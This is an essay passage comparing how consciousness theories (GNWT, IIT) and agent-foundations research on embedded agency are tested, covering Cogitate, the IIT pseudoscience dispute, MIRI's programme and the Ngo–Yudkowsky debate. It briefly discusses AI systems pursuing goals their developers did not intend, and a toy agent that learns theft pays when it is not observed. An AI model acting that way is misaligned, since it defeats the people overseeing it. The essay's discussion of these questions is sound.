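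These changes may improve the theory, but they make its account of what happens when a picture disappears harder to falsify. The new prediction of continued activity could make up for that, since it rules out the silence that GNWT allowed before. But GNWT passes the timing test as long as the right responses occur when the stimulus begins, and its supporters have not agreed to treat the theory as having failed if the new prediction is wrong.

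Another weakness of the pass criteria is that both theories could pass. Suppose that silencing a mouse's prefrontal cortex makes the information in the parietal cortex, further back, less accurate but doesn't remove it. GNWT passes that part of the test because the accuracy fell, and IIT passes because the information is still there. Passing both would be correct if the truth lies somewhere between the theories, but the experiment wouldn't have separated them. The researchers say they don't expect definitive proof for or against either theory, and treat the results as evidence about the brain that could bear on many theories.

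A third collaboration, INTREPID, compares IIT with predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects the errors. In this comparison, IIT makes an unusually bold prediction about silent neurons. If they contribute to an experience, disabling them should change it even though they weren't firing. Negro says no other neuroscientific theory predicts this. The prediction also follows more directly from IIT's central idea than the claim about the back of the brain does, because it depends on what neurons can do to each other and not on where they are. If experimenters can disable silent neurons without disturbing the active ones, IIT's supporters would find it hard to blame a failed prediction on anatomy. Chis-Ciure, writing in November 2026, describes tests of pairs of theories other than GNWT and IIT as still under way, so it is too early to say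 whether a bolder prediction produces a clearer result.

### Did the test come too early?

If the aim was to choose between GNWT and IIT, Cogitate came too early. Neither theory's predictions were derived from its central claims strictly enough for a failed prediction to count against those claims. Supporters of the two theories interpreted the same recordings differently, much as Meehl would have expected, and both theories survived. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, found a similar pattern with other widely debated evidence in the field. That evidence had done little to advance the debates between theories, even though progress ought to be easiest in these cases.

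The experiment was more useful for finding out what the theories predict. GNWT's supporters had to commit to an answer about how the brain keeps an experience going while someone looks at an unchanging picture, which researchers had hardly studied. Their answer turned out to depend on whether people notice a picture vanish, which nobody had checked. IIT's supporters learned that they hadn't settled which brain rhythms they were predicting. Mudrik, who helped to lead Cogitate, writes in *Using Prediction Maps to Guide Theory Testing* that a key insight from such tests is that many theories are still too underdeveloped to test stringently. Muehlhauser had made that complaint in 2017 without an experiment, but it was harder for the supporters to dismiss once their theories had failed tests that they had designed themselves.

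Some of the findings will also be useful even if both theories are wrong. Any future account of the prefrontal cortex has to explain why it responded strongly to new faces but carried so little information about which way the faces were turned. The team has released its recordings, including the MEG data described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, so people with other theories can examine them. Goodale and Owen, who want data to come before grand theories, could welcome the findings and recordings without caring whether GNWT or IIT is right.

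Supporters could have learned much of the rest more cheaply. Writing out the derivation chain would probably have exposed the disagreement about frequencies, and a small pilot study could have asked people whether they noticed the pictures disappear. Adversarial collaboration is still useful, since rivals have every reason to look for gaps that a theory's supporters miss, but the rivals should meet long before anyone books a scanner. Each side could begin by naming a result that would make it give up a central claim. If neither side can name one, a large experiment may still teach them something about the brain, but they shouldn't expect it to decide between their theories.

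## What would count as a test of embedded agency?

Supporters of GNWT and IIT agreed that an experiment could count for or against their theories. But Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, says it is hard to see how an experiment would even be relevant to his work. Agent foundations is mathematical research into what agents are and how they reason, and embedded agency is one of its main subjects. Altair reads mathematics books, thinks, and tries to prove theorems. Whether he should be testing something depends on what kind of claims he and his colleagues make.

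### Agents inside their own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, as people and robots do. Her decision is itself a fact about that world, and she is too small to store a complete model of it. She can also alter herself, perhaps in ways she would regret, and she is made of parts that may work against each other.

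Theorists understand Alexei fairly well. Marcus Hutter's model AIXI describes an ideal agent that considers every computer program that might be producing what it observes. The agent gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count more, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This agent is much bigger than its world. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI can't be one of the programs it considers.

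Emmy can't just use a less demanding version, because standard methods of learning often assume that the truth is on the learner's list of hypotheses. Suppose a learner thinks a coin must land heads either 70% or 30% of the time, when it is really fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. If the learner starts with even odds, it is almost certain of 70% whenever heads are ten ahead, at nearly 4,800 to 1, and just as certain of 30% whenever tails are ten ahead. With a fair coin, both will keep happening forever. An agent smaller than its world risks this problem, because a full description of that world is too big to be one of its hypotheses.

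### The program that takes five dollars

Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program for an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The program has access to its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the program takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

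This looks safe, since the $10 really is worth more. But if the program has enough time to search, it always takes the $5. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Roughly, if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument then goes as follows:

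1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The program will find it, compare $5 with $0, and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the program takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
4. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The program can prove this too, by working through the same steps.
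5. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof of P. The program finds it and takes the $5.

The program makes no logical mistake, and more reasoning won't help it. It goes wrong because the "if" of ordinary logic doesn't reliably show what would happen if it acted differently. A person who knows they will take the $10 can still easily see that taking the $5 would leave them with less. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making includes something they don't yet understand.

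"Embedded Agency" uses the puzzle of an agent offered $5 or $10 to show that a natural way of describing choice fails even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum. The paper doesn't predict that real machines will take the $5, so an AI system that takes the $10 doesn't count against it.

### Clearing up confusion

Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *2018 Update* calls the aim of such research "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, a child might subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals 0. Georg Cantor and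 others later worked out better concepts, which students can now learn without being as clever as Cantor.

MIRI's staff thought that ideas such as "optimisation" were still in the earlier state. This worried them because developers can build a powerful AI system by trial and error without understanding it, and the system may then pursue something they didn't intend. Evolution produced human brains that way, and people now use birth control even though evolution selected for reproduction. To explain why they weren't working directly on safety techniques, the staff cited an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, in which people try to land on the moon before they know calculus or Newton's mechanics. Someone studying the mathematics of orbits in that world wouldn't be designing any part of a rocket, but the rocket's designers would badly need the results.

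The analogy is a good answer to people who demand immediate applications, but a weaker one to people who want a test. Newton's mechanics applied to planets, tides and falling bodies, and it passed plenty of tests before anyone built a moon rocket. MIRI's other historical examples are mixed too. Michael Faraday had good intuitions about electricity and magnetism long before James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations, but he developed those intuitions in a laboratory. Cantor didn't need a laboratory, because he was working on a problem within mathematics.

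MIRI admitted that, for the time being, outsiders would have to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. It had also decided to keep much of its new research private by default, so outsiders often couldn't examine the arguments either.

### Proof, prediction or judgement?

Researchers on embedded agency make several kinds of claim, and different things would count against each:

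| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The program described above takes the $5 | A mistake in the proof |
| An agent ought to choose in a certain way | A case where choosing that way seems clearly unwise |
| People make decisions in a way that current theories don't capture | An existing theory that already explains how they do it |
| AI developers won't clear up these confusions just by building better systems | Developers doing exactly that |

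A proof can settle only the first of these. The claim about AI developers is a forecast, and it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to fund the research. Demski and Garrabrant consider it likely but don't argue for it in detail, and they present their problems mainly as an intellectual puzzle.

Claims about how an agent ought to choose are the hardest to test. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice gets a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. He then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever her card is high. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say 0.5, and she loses 25 cents every time.

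According to "updateless" decision theory, Alice should hide even a low card, because before seeing it she would have committed to hiding it. The arithmetic is beyond dispute. But a player who shows a low card doesn't refute the theory, because the theory is about how she should play. Critics can only ask whether the advice is wise, in this game and in others.

### How far does the comparison with computing go?

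Altair thinks his work isn't quite mathematics or science. He wants to understand something real, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical, and he isn't yet sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. He compares this with the theory of computation. A computation is the same whether a person or a chip carries it out, so once mathematicians had a good definition, they could discover a great deal without checking their results against any machine. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have done this, because people need some experience to point them towards the idea of a computing machine. But he believes that he and his colleagues already have enough experience of agents.

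That is hard to know in advance. Mateusz Bagiński, commenting on the post, suggests that agency may be more like the complex systems that researchers have to observe and simulate as well as reason about. His example is Kleiber's law, under which an animal 16 times heavier than another typically uses only about 8 times as much energy. Theorists derived the law from the way blood vessels and similar networks branch, but only after biologists had noticed the pattern.

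An anonymous critic objects that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition. The critic says people remember the mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Another commenter, aysja, replies that people also forget most experiments, and that thought experiments by Galileo and Einstein produced some of the most important concepts in science. The critic answers that those ideas became reliable only because scientists went on to check them. This seems right, but it only supports testing ideas eventually and doesn't settle how long theorists may work first.

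The history of computing suggests one way to check a definition without an experiment. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined computation in very different ways, but their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. That was good evidence that they had found something real. If several groups started from different ideas of an agent and arrived at equivalent definitions, that would be evidence for those definitions too, provided the groups hadn't all borrowed the same assumptions.

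Altair's position is less extreme than his remark about experiments suggests, and he and his critics disagree mainly about when to test. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations with string theory, saying that researchers in both fields choose questions that experiments can't test. Altair replied that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and he plans to look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he doesn't have one yet, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

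### Is agency like momentum or like fitness?

How long it makes sense to wait depends partly on whether a precise theory of agency exists. Issawiki's *Something like realism about rationality* traces one name for this dispute to Richard Ngo, who introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He used it for a mindset in which intelligence and reasoning are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum precisely and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a short formula for an animal's fitness in terms of simpler traits, because it depends on the whole animal and its surroundings.

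Someone could think agency is like fitness and still want a theory of it, since Darwin explained a great deal about living things without a formula for fitness. The comparison matters more when people want to build on the theory, because small doubts about each step add up over a long chain of reasoning, as they do with auxiliary assumptions. MIRI wanted concepts precise enough to direct very powerful systems, so a theory of agency like Darwin's might be true and useful but too imprecise for that purpose.

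Issawiki adds that people disagree about what the dispute is about. This makes a single experiment unlikely to settle it. A precise theory that worked would support the comparison with momentum, while repeated failures to find one would gradually count against it. In a reply to Altair's post, Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now basically endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism.

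### What a theorem can rule out

One of the programme's best-known results is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. They wanted to know how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't had time to prove or disprove. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. On that theory, an agent that knows its own code already knows everything it will do, which brings back the problem with the $5.

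Garrabrant and his colleagues treated the probabilities as prices in a market. A ticket might pay $1 if a certain digit of π, far beyond those anyone has computed, is a 7. If tickets like this kept selling for 50 cents, a trader could sell them for many different digits and make an average of about 40 cents per ticket, because only about one in ten would pay out. The team proved that a computer program can set prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If no fast method can predict the digits, the prices must settle near 10 cents.

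The proof refutes the claim that no program could assign such probabilities sensibly, at least by this standard of "sensibly". It doesn't show that mathematicians reason this way, and the program is far too slow for practical use. MIRI called the result an interesting hint about why people say "probably" in mathematics, not a full answer. Demski and Garrabrant say that their answers "don't need to run", because the aim is to understand something that will also be relevant to practical programs. They add a fair warning that whatever makes a model impractical may also make it too unlike what they want to understand.

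Theorems can also show that a plan won't work. Suppose someone who can't understand a program's code plans to trust it to print only 1s once they have seen it print enough of them. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be completely sure, the observer would have to watch for longer than the longest such delay among programs of the same length, and that delay grows with program length faster than any function a computer can calculate. So observation alone can't give complete assurance about programs in general.

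This is a strong result about the worst case, but it doesn't show how often the programs people build behave like that, or how much reassurance an ordinary test provides. Finding out would require studying real programs.

### Looking for counterexamples

Theorists can also test a proposal by looking for a case where it goes wrong, and *Embedded Agency* contains many such attempts. One repair makes the program that takes the $5 look for the shortest proofs first and then take whichever bill they show to be better. This works in the original puzzle because it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But if someone rewrites the code of the world so that it behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the misleading proof becomes the shorter one.

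An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can still choose an action for a terrible reason. It calculates the probability of an outcome B if it does A by dividing the probability of both by the probability of A. If the agent is certain it won't do A, this gives 0/0, which is undefined. The agent can avoid this by staying slightly unsure of its own action, since its hardware might fail. But Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent of this kind that nearly always takes the left-hand path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and other bad things would follow, so it keeps going left.

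Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random and learn from what happens. Suppose this agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may not foresee or punish a rare, random theft, so the agent may learn that stealing is worthwhile. But if its policy were to steal, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it.

These cases refute definite proposals and take almost no effort to produce, but they work only if people agree that the agent has chosen badly. Nobody disputes that $10 is better than $5, but people disagree much more about which choice is best when agents can predict each other. A proposal may also survive only because nobody has yet found a case that refutes it. And a theorist can spend years fixing failures that no real agent would encounter, though a scenario in which an interviewer reads an applicant's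 code is more realistic when the applicant is software.

### Measuring a concept

Someone has to operationalise a definition to find out whether it fits anything real. Altair's anonymous critic suggests a reasonable place to start. People and current AI systems seem to behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and a theory of agency ought to help predict which. Altair argues that experiments on existing AI models wouldn't help him because they don't yet display what he is trying to understand. That may be a good reason not to collect data now, but a finished theory should still apply to these models, since he says he wants one that does.

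John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis seems easier to turn into a test than much of this work. Roughly, the idea is that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature", because the structure of the world makes those concepts good summaries of it. Researchers could train AI systems with different designs and compare the concepts they form. A match would be weak support if all the systems had learned from human writing, which is full of human concepts. If the concepts differed, the result would be hard to interpret unless supporters had said beforehand which ones should match, and how closely.

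According to the same critic, Wentworth tried to turn his theory into a practical product and failed. The critic also quotes a comment Wentworth made two years earlier, that theory advancing faster than expected while practice lagged was a potential sign of losing touch with reality. Wentworth wasn't very worried at the time, but he deserves credit for naming a warning sign before the failure. However, a product can fail because of poor engineering as well as poor theory, and the critic isn't neutral, since he thinks the whole field is misguided.

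At least one researcher, Cole Wyeth, reports a successful prediction. He expected large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to be reasonably good at predicting sequences generated by random computer programs, even without special training. The ideal method for this task weights programs as AIXI does, favouring short ones. Wyeth says the models apparently do perform well, but calls the evidence "very loose". The result is also not very surprising, since someone who had never heard of AIXI might expect a system trained on a huge variety of text to be good at finding simple patterns. And the prediction draws on the theory of Alexei, so we would learn little from it about Emmy even if it were riskier.

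### What became of the programme

Agent foundations became MIRI's main focus in 2013. Besides logical induction, its researchers developed several decision theories and found ways for programs that can read each other's code to cooperate. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) picks out two newer frameworks. In Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", the boundary between an agent and its world depends on how someone divides up the situation. Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism" is for agents, like the learner with the fair coin, whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

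By Lakatos's standards this is a thin record, because the researchers produced plenty of mathematics but hardly any new facts about the world. They could reply that they were trying to clarify problems, and that logical induction did so. One MIRI employee, giving a personal view, later called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. That is evidence that the ideas were influential, but wrong ideas can be influential too, and the vortex atom was also widely discussed.

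MIRI's experience with a separate project is a reason to be cautious about insiders' judgements. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and control, partly by building software to test its researchers' intuitions. The following year its staff wrote that none of them expected this research to die soon. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reported that it had "largely failed". He couldn't say whether the theory was flawed, the researchers had carried it out badly, or the problem was too hard. This wasn't a judgement on embedded agency research, which continued. But MIRI had asked outsiders to rely heavily on its own sense of progress, which was wrong in this case.

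MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its new priority was public communication and policy. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone learning to make advanced AI safe in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt its development. At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, explaining that AI was advancing quickly and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough. In August, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

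MIRI's leaders stopped pursuing the team's ideas because they thought too little time remained before advanced AI arrived, not because anyone had refuted the ideas. Someone who expected advanced AI to take another fifty years could have looked at the same results and decided to continue. The decision is therefore better evidence of MIRI's forecasts than of whether the ideas are correct.

A smaller, more scattered group has continued the work. Some former members of the team planned to work independently, and the research group Dovetail studies the mathematics of AI agents. For 2025, the AI safety research survey Shallow Review listed 10 papers on agent foundations and 4 on "tiling agents", the study of how an agent can modify itself without losing its goals.

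### When proofs become cheap

The mathematical part of this work may now cost far less than it did when MIRI gave it up. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten problems, each with no progress on its main question for at least a decade. OpenAI says each solution cost under $2,000, though it didn't say how much it spent on problems it failed to solve. It also published versions of the proofs that a computer can check.

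Earlier in 2026, researchers on agency were getting less help from AI. In the online discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), one of them said that AI models were most useful for finding known results and writing code. The models could sometimes complete a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. When asked for new theory, they almost always produced relevant-sounding nonsense. The researcher was still testing newer models and hadn't reached a verdict on them. By October, *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post from a project that Ngo mentored, acknowledged substantial AI help with its mathematics. The post is about players who end up working against their own future selves.

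Mathematicians already agreed on precise statements of the ten problems OpenAI chose, but nobody has an agreed statement of what "would have happened" if the program had taken the $10, and finding one is much of the work. Quick proofs should still make it easier to discard bad proposals. A theorist with a new definition could ask an AI system to look for cases that break it, and might have an answer the same day. But the theorist would still have to decide whether those cases matter, and whether the definition describes any real agent. AI systems will also make it easy to prove theorems that nobody needs, so the number of theorems will be an even worse measure of progress.

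Faster theorem proving also affects the argument about the deadline. Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on the work because they thought it was too slow. If AI makes it ten times faster, they have a reason to reconsider, unless the same advances have brought the systems they fear closer by at least as much.

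## Should rival schools argue before their theories are worked out?

Theorists tend to look for counterexamples to their own proposals where they already expect trouble, so there is good reason to show unfinished work to rivals, who look elsewhere. Muehlhauser nevertheless wanted schools of consciousness research to argue with each other less and spend longer working out what their own assumptions imply.

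There are good reasons to follow his advice. People who have defended a theory in public find it harder to give up, because they have a reputation to protect. Debates between vague theories seldom settle anything, because neither side can show that the theories contradict each other. The schools may also be using the same word for different phenomena. Theorists who are busy persuading outsiders have less time to define their terms.

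But some gaps in a theory are much easier to see from outside. Albantakis, who works on IIT, pointed out that a tiny network seems to meet GNWT's conditions for consciousness, and critics of IIT devised the unfolded networks that its supporters still have to explain. Schools that avoid each other can also drift apart. Most experiments supporting IIT already use different methods from those supporting Lamme's theory. If this continues long enough, there may be no experiment that both schools consider relevant.

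### Schools without a paradigm

The historian Thomas Kuhn described fields in this condition in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). They have no paradigm, which is roughly an achievement that everyone in a field accepts as a model for further work. Before Newton, people who studied light belonged to several schools, and each emphasised the effects its own theory explained best. Writers couldn't take any shared beliefs for granted, so they kept starting again from the foundations and wrote as much for rival schools as about nature.

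Research on electricity was similar in the early eighteenth century. Some researchers thought attraction was basic and repulsion a side effect, while others thought the two were equally basic. A third group thought electricity was a fluid, and some of its members tried to collect it in a jar of water and got a severe shock when they touched the water. The best argument for Benjamin Franklin's theory was its explanation of this device, the Leyden jar. Most researchers came to accept the theory even though it couldn't explain every case of repulsion, and they could then stop arguing about fundamentals and do more precise work.

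This supports Muehlhauser up to a point, since the jar came from people acting on their own school's assumption. But the schools stopped arguing because Franklin had succeeded, and Kuhn's account doesn't show that arguing less would have brought success sooner. The jar impressed the other schools because anyone could touch it and get the same shock. Consciousness researchers don't yet have a result like that, which every school accepts and one school explains far better than the rest.

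### The pseudoscience letter

The most public argument between these schools began with news coverage. When the first Cogitate results came out in June 2023, many journalists presented IIT as the winner. According to the Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg, the consciousness researcher Megan Peters was frustrated that most of them mentioned only two theories, and angrier when they called IIT "leading" or "well-established". Her former mentor Hakwan Lau began drafting a protest.

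On 16 September, 124 scientists and philosophers called IIT pseudoscience in an open letter. Medical Xpress (2023) described this as unprecedented in the field and warned of lasting damage. The signatories objected that IIT might count even plants as conscious, and said the pseudoscience label should apply until the theory as a whole was testable, "not just some hand-picked auxiliary components" (quoted in Daily Nous, *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*). But Cogitate hadn't tested the core of GNWT either, and the signatories didn't call GNWT pseudoscience.

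Eighteen months later, many of the same people made a more careful case in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, *Nature Neuroscience*, 2025). They start with IIT's axioms, which its supporters consider irrefutable truths about every experience. The axioms have changed between versions of the theory, and so has the formula for Φ, which supporters can't derive from the axioms without further assumptions. Klincewicz and colleagues consider it impossible even in principle to calculate Φ for a whole brain, because the calculation would have to cover every scale from quantum effects to brain regions. They also object that IIT attributes consciousness to inactive grids of logic gates. Since this consciousness would have no observable effects, they think supporters might as well say that the grids have souls.

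They exempt research that IIT merely inspired, such as studies of how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is during waking, sleep and anaesthesia. They consider this good science but don't think it supports IIT, because other theories predict the same results, which is much the same reason Graziano gave. They ask instead for a measure derived directly from IIT's mathematics, as physicists can derive a pendulum's velocity from the equation for its motion. This request is the most useful part of the paper, because it identifies something missing that IIT's supporters could try to supply.

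The word "pseudoscience" is harder to justify. Klincewicz and colleagues apply it to untestable claims presented as science, and part of their evidence is that supporters have oversold IIT. But they concede that overselling a theory doesn't make it unscientific. The charge that IIT's core is untestable also seems too strong, since the prediction about disabling silent neurons follows fairly directly from the theory's central idea. Klincewicz and colleagues give GNWT as an example of a proper scientific theory, because it would be challenged if someone consciously saw something and the relevant information was missing from a network that includes the prefrontal cortex. Cogitate found something close to this when it looked for information about which way faces were turned, and GNWT's supporters kept their theory. They may have been right to keep it, but then IIT's supporters deserve some patience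 too.

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness* that IIT starts from experience and accounts for it in objective, testable terms. They said the accusation exposed a crisis in the dominant paradigm, computational functionalism (roughly, the view that a system is conscious because of the computations it performs). According to The New York Times (2025), they also wrote that the 2023 letter had "much fervor and little fact".

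This disagreement fits Kuhn's idea of a clash of paradigms quite well, though calling it that doesn't help either side decide what to do next. IIT's supporters begin with experience and ask what kind of physical system could account for it, whereas most of their critics begin with what people do and report. The critics find the idea of a conscious but idle grid absurd, while supporters accept it as a surprising consequence of a good theory.

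In the same issue of the journal, two outsiders to the quarrel, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), responded with *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*. Scientific American reports that they defended "the right to be wrong and perhaps even the duty to be bold", and that Seth called the letter an attempted "scientific excommunication". Seth doesn't support IIT and has criticised it, and he agreed that theories in the field need to become more precise. In Nautilus, he mentions a survey at the field's main conference in which nearly half of respondents called IIT definitely or probably promising.

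We have reason to pursue a theory if it is promising and reason to accept it if it is "well-established", the description of IIT that angered Peters. IIT could easily be promising without being established. The critics had a good case against the news coverage, as Seth did against treating IIT as outside science. If the signatories had objected only to the exaggeration, I suspect many people who found IIT promising could have signed too.

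The dispute made the critics' arguments more definite, but it didn't bring the two sides closer. In 2025 the critics were still using the word "pseudoscience" and IIT's supporters were still insisting that the theory was testable. Adrien Doerig, a contributor to the 2025 paper, had already shown a better way to criticise IIT with the unfolding argument of 2019. The letter gave IIT's supporters a label to reject, whereas the unfolding argument had four numbered premises, so Usher and colleagues could say which ones they rejected and why.

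The damage seems to have been limited, at least among some leading researchers. Axel Cleeremans, who also contributed to the critics' paper, published a review that October with Mudrik and with Seth, who had opposed the letter. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) discusses where the field is and where it is going. Goodale and Owen contributed to the critics' paper too, and by 2026 they were making a similar complaint about grand theories in general.

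### Five theories, one set of questions

Meanwhile, supporters of five theories had a calmer exchange at a 2022 conference. Each publicly explained what their theory was meant to explain, what mechanism it proposed and what it assumed. They then discussed what evidence could refute each theory. The five were GNWT, IIT, Lamme's theory, predictive processing and higher-order theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. The discussion became *Unpacking the Complexities of Consciousness*, published early in 2025.

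The participants found more controversy than agreement, even about what consciousness is and how to recognise it, but they could now say where some of the disagreements were. Mudrik and her co-authors write that all the theories are attempts to explain the mechanisms behind experience, and that many address what distinguishes brain processes that come with experience from those that don't. Some also address what makes one experience different from another, such as seeing red from seeing green, though researchers have studied this much less. IIT's supporters say that a system's cause-effect structure determines these differences between experiences. If GNWT's supporters are explaining only why some brain processes come with experience, the two theories aren't rival explanations of why red looks different from green.

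Several people took part in both exchanges. Melanie Boly, who represented IIT in the five-theory paper, also signed the reply to the critics. Stephen Fleming, who works on higher-order theories, contributed to the critics' paper, and Seth co-wrote the outsiders' response. Within about a month, the same researchers helped produce both a joint account of their disagreements and an exchange of accusations. The theories were equally unfinished in both cases, so the format probably explains much of the difference. The comparison isn't perfect, since a jointly written paper is bound to be more polite, and agreeing on questions was easier than agreeing on answers would have been.

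### What had utility theory predicted?

AI researchers have had a similar argument about a theory of how capable minds work. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks any AI that can solve many new problems will tend to make decisions roughly like this, which is partly why he expects advanced AI to be catastrophic. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the idea in a long online conversation in September 2021, with Nate Soares moderating.

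Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with utility theory. Yudkowsky said there weren't many, because its predictions were usually common sense already. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. That impresses nobody because everyone already knew it, but the theory still explains it, and people could have evolved to enjoy rolling down hills instead. Similarly, utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. For example, if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, they will look for another.

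Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is some evidence for a theory. But he said people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits, and that advance predictions are about the only reliable protection against this. He added that evolutionary theory had produced new predictions as well as obvious ones, and he expected the same of any theory as deep as Yudkowsky thought this one was. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, and that people who refuse to draw conclusions from them will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it.

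Yudkowsky was right that old evidence can support a theory, but it supports a theory much less if the theory is easy to adjust, and it isn't clear how easily utility theory can be adjusted. When Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money for the sake of honour, Yudkowsky said that either honour helps the agent reach some other goal, or pressure to achieve other goals wouldn't have produced honour. Neither possibility counts against the theory as he stated it, though he may have had a more definite one in mind.

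In the comments, John Wentworth came closer to meeting Ngo's demand. He predicted that at any given time, researchers could assign a value to each chemical in a bacterium, including its energy supply, so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose turning chemical A into B uses energy worth e, and so does turning B back into A. If the cell promotes both reactions at the same time, B must be worth at least e more than A, and A at least e more than B. That is impossible, so a cell that did this would contradict his prediction.

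Wentworth expected some exceptions, because a cell may burn energy to respond quickly to changes. But he predicted that researchers who investigated an exception would find a purpose like this, and said that failing to find one would count heavily against the theory. Ngo called the example very useful. It gave the two sides something definite to examine, though the prediction isn't especially risky, since anyone who believes in natural selection would expect bacteria to avoid waste. It also doesn't show how an AI will behave.

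The comments also clarified the disagreement. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was wrongly treating utility theory like Newton's theory of gravity, when it was more like calculus or probability theory. He said the right question was how we know a real system resembles the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense outside a few artificial cases. Being asked how utility theory was wrong about AI felt to him like being asked how fluid dynamics was wrong about the economy, where money also "flows". He wanted predictions mainly to find out whether Yudkowsky had a precise concept or only a suggestive metaphor.

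The discussion ended there. Soares had suggested that their underlying disagreement was about which conclusions people may draw from which observations. Ngo said he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but hadn't changed his mind much. He has since moved closer to believing in a precise theory of rationality, though possibly for other reasons.

### Looking for a test

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find an experiment whose result they would predict differently. Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, did only shallow thinking, and that real science needed something deeper. Ngo proposed giving an economics textbook to someone less intelligent than 90% of people and comparing their answers with GPT-3's a month later. Yudkowsky objected that the comparison was unfair because GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. He added that even a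 model that could hold its own against an economics professor might only be repeating arguments it had read. He also didn't trust peer review enough to let well-reviewed papers settle the question.

These were reasonable objections, but together they ruled out most of the tests anyone could run. Ngo did predict that AI could do mathematics with shallow thinking, but Yudkowsky also sensed that mathematics was shallower than science. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that experts had been unable to solve for years, but this doesn't favour either of them. To judge the prediction, they would also need to agree on how to tell whether those systems were thinking deeply, and they hadn't.

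Yudkowsky had a fair complaint about how people apply these standards. He asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions from a well-known essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI's effects on the economy to build up more gradually. Asking only one side for predictions can make that side look worse even when its rivals have no better record.

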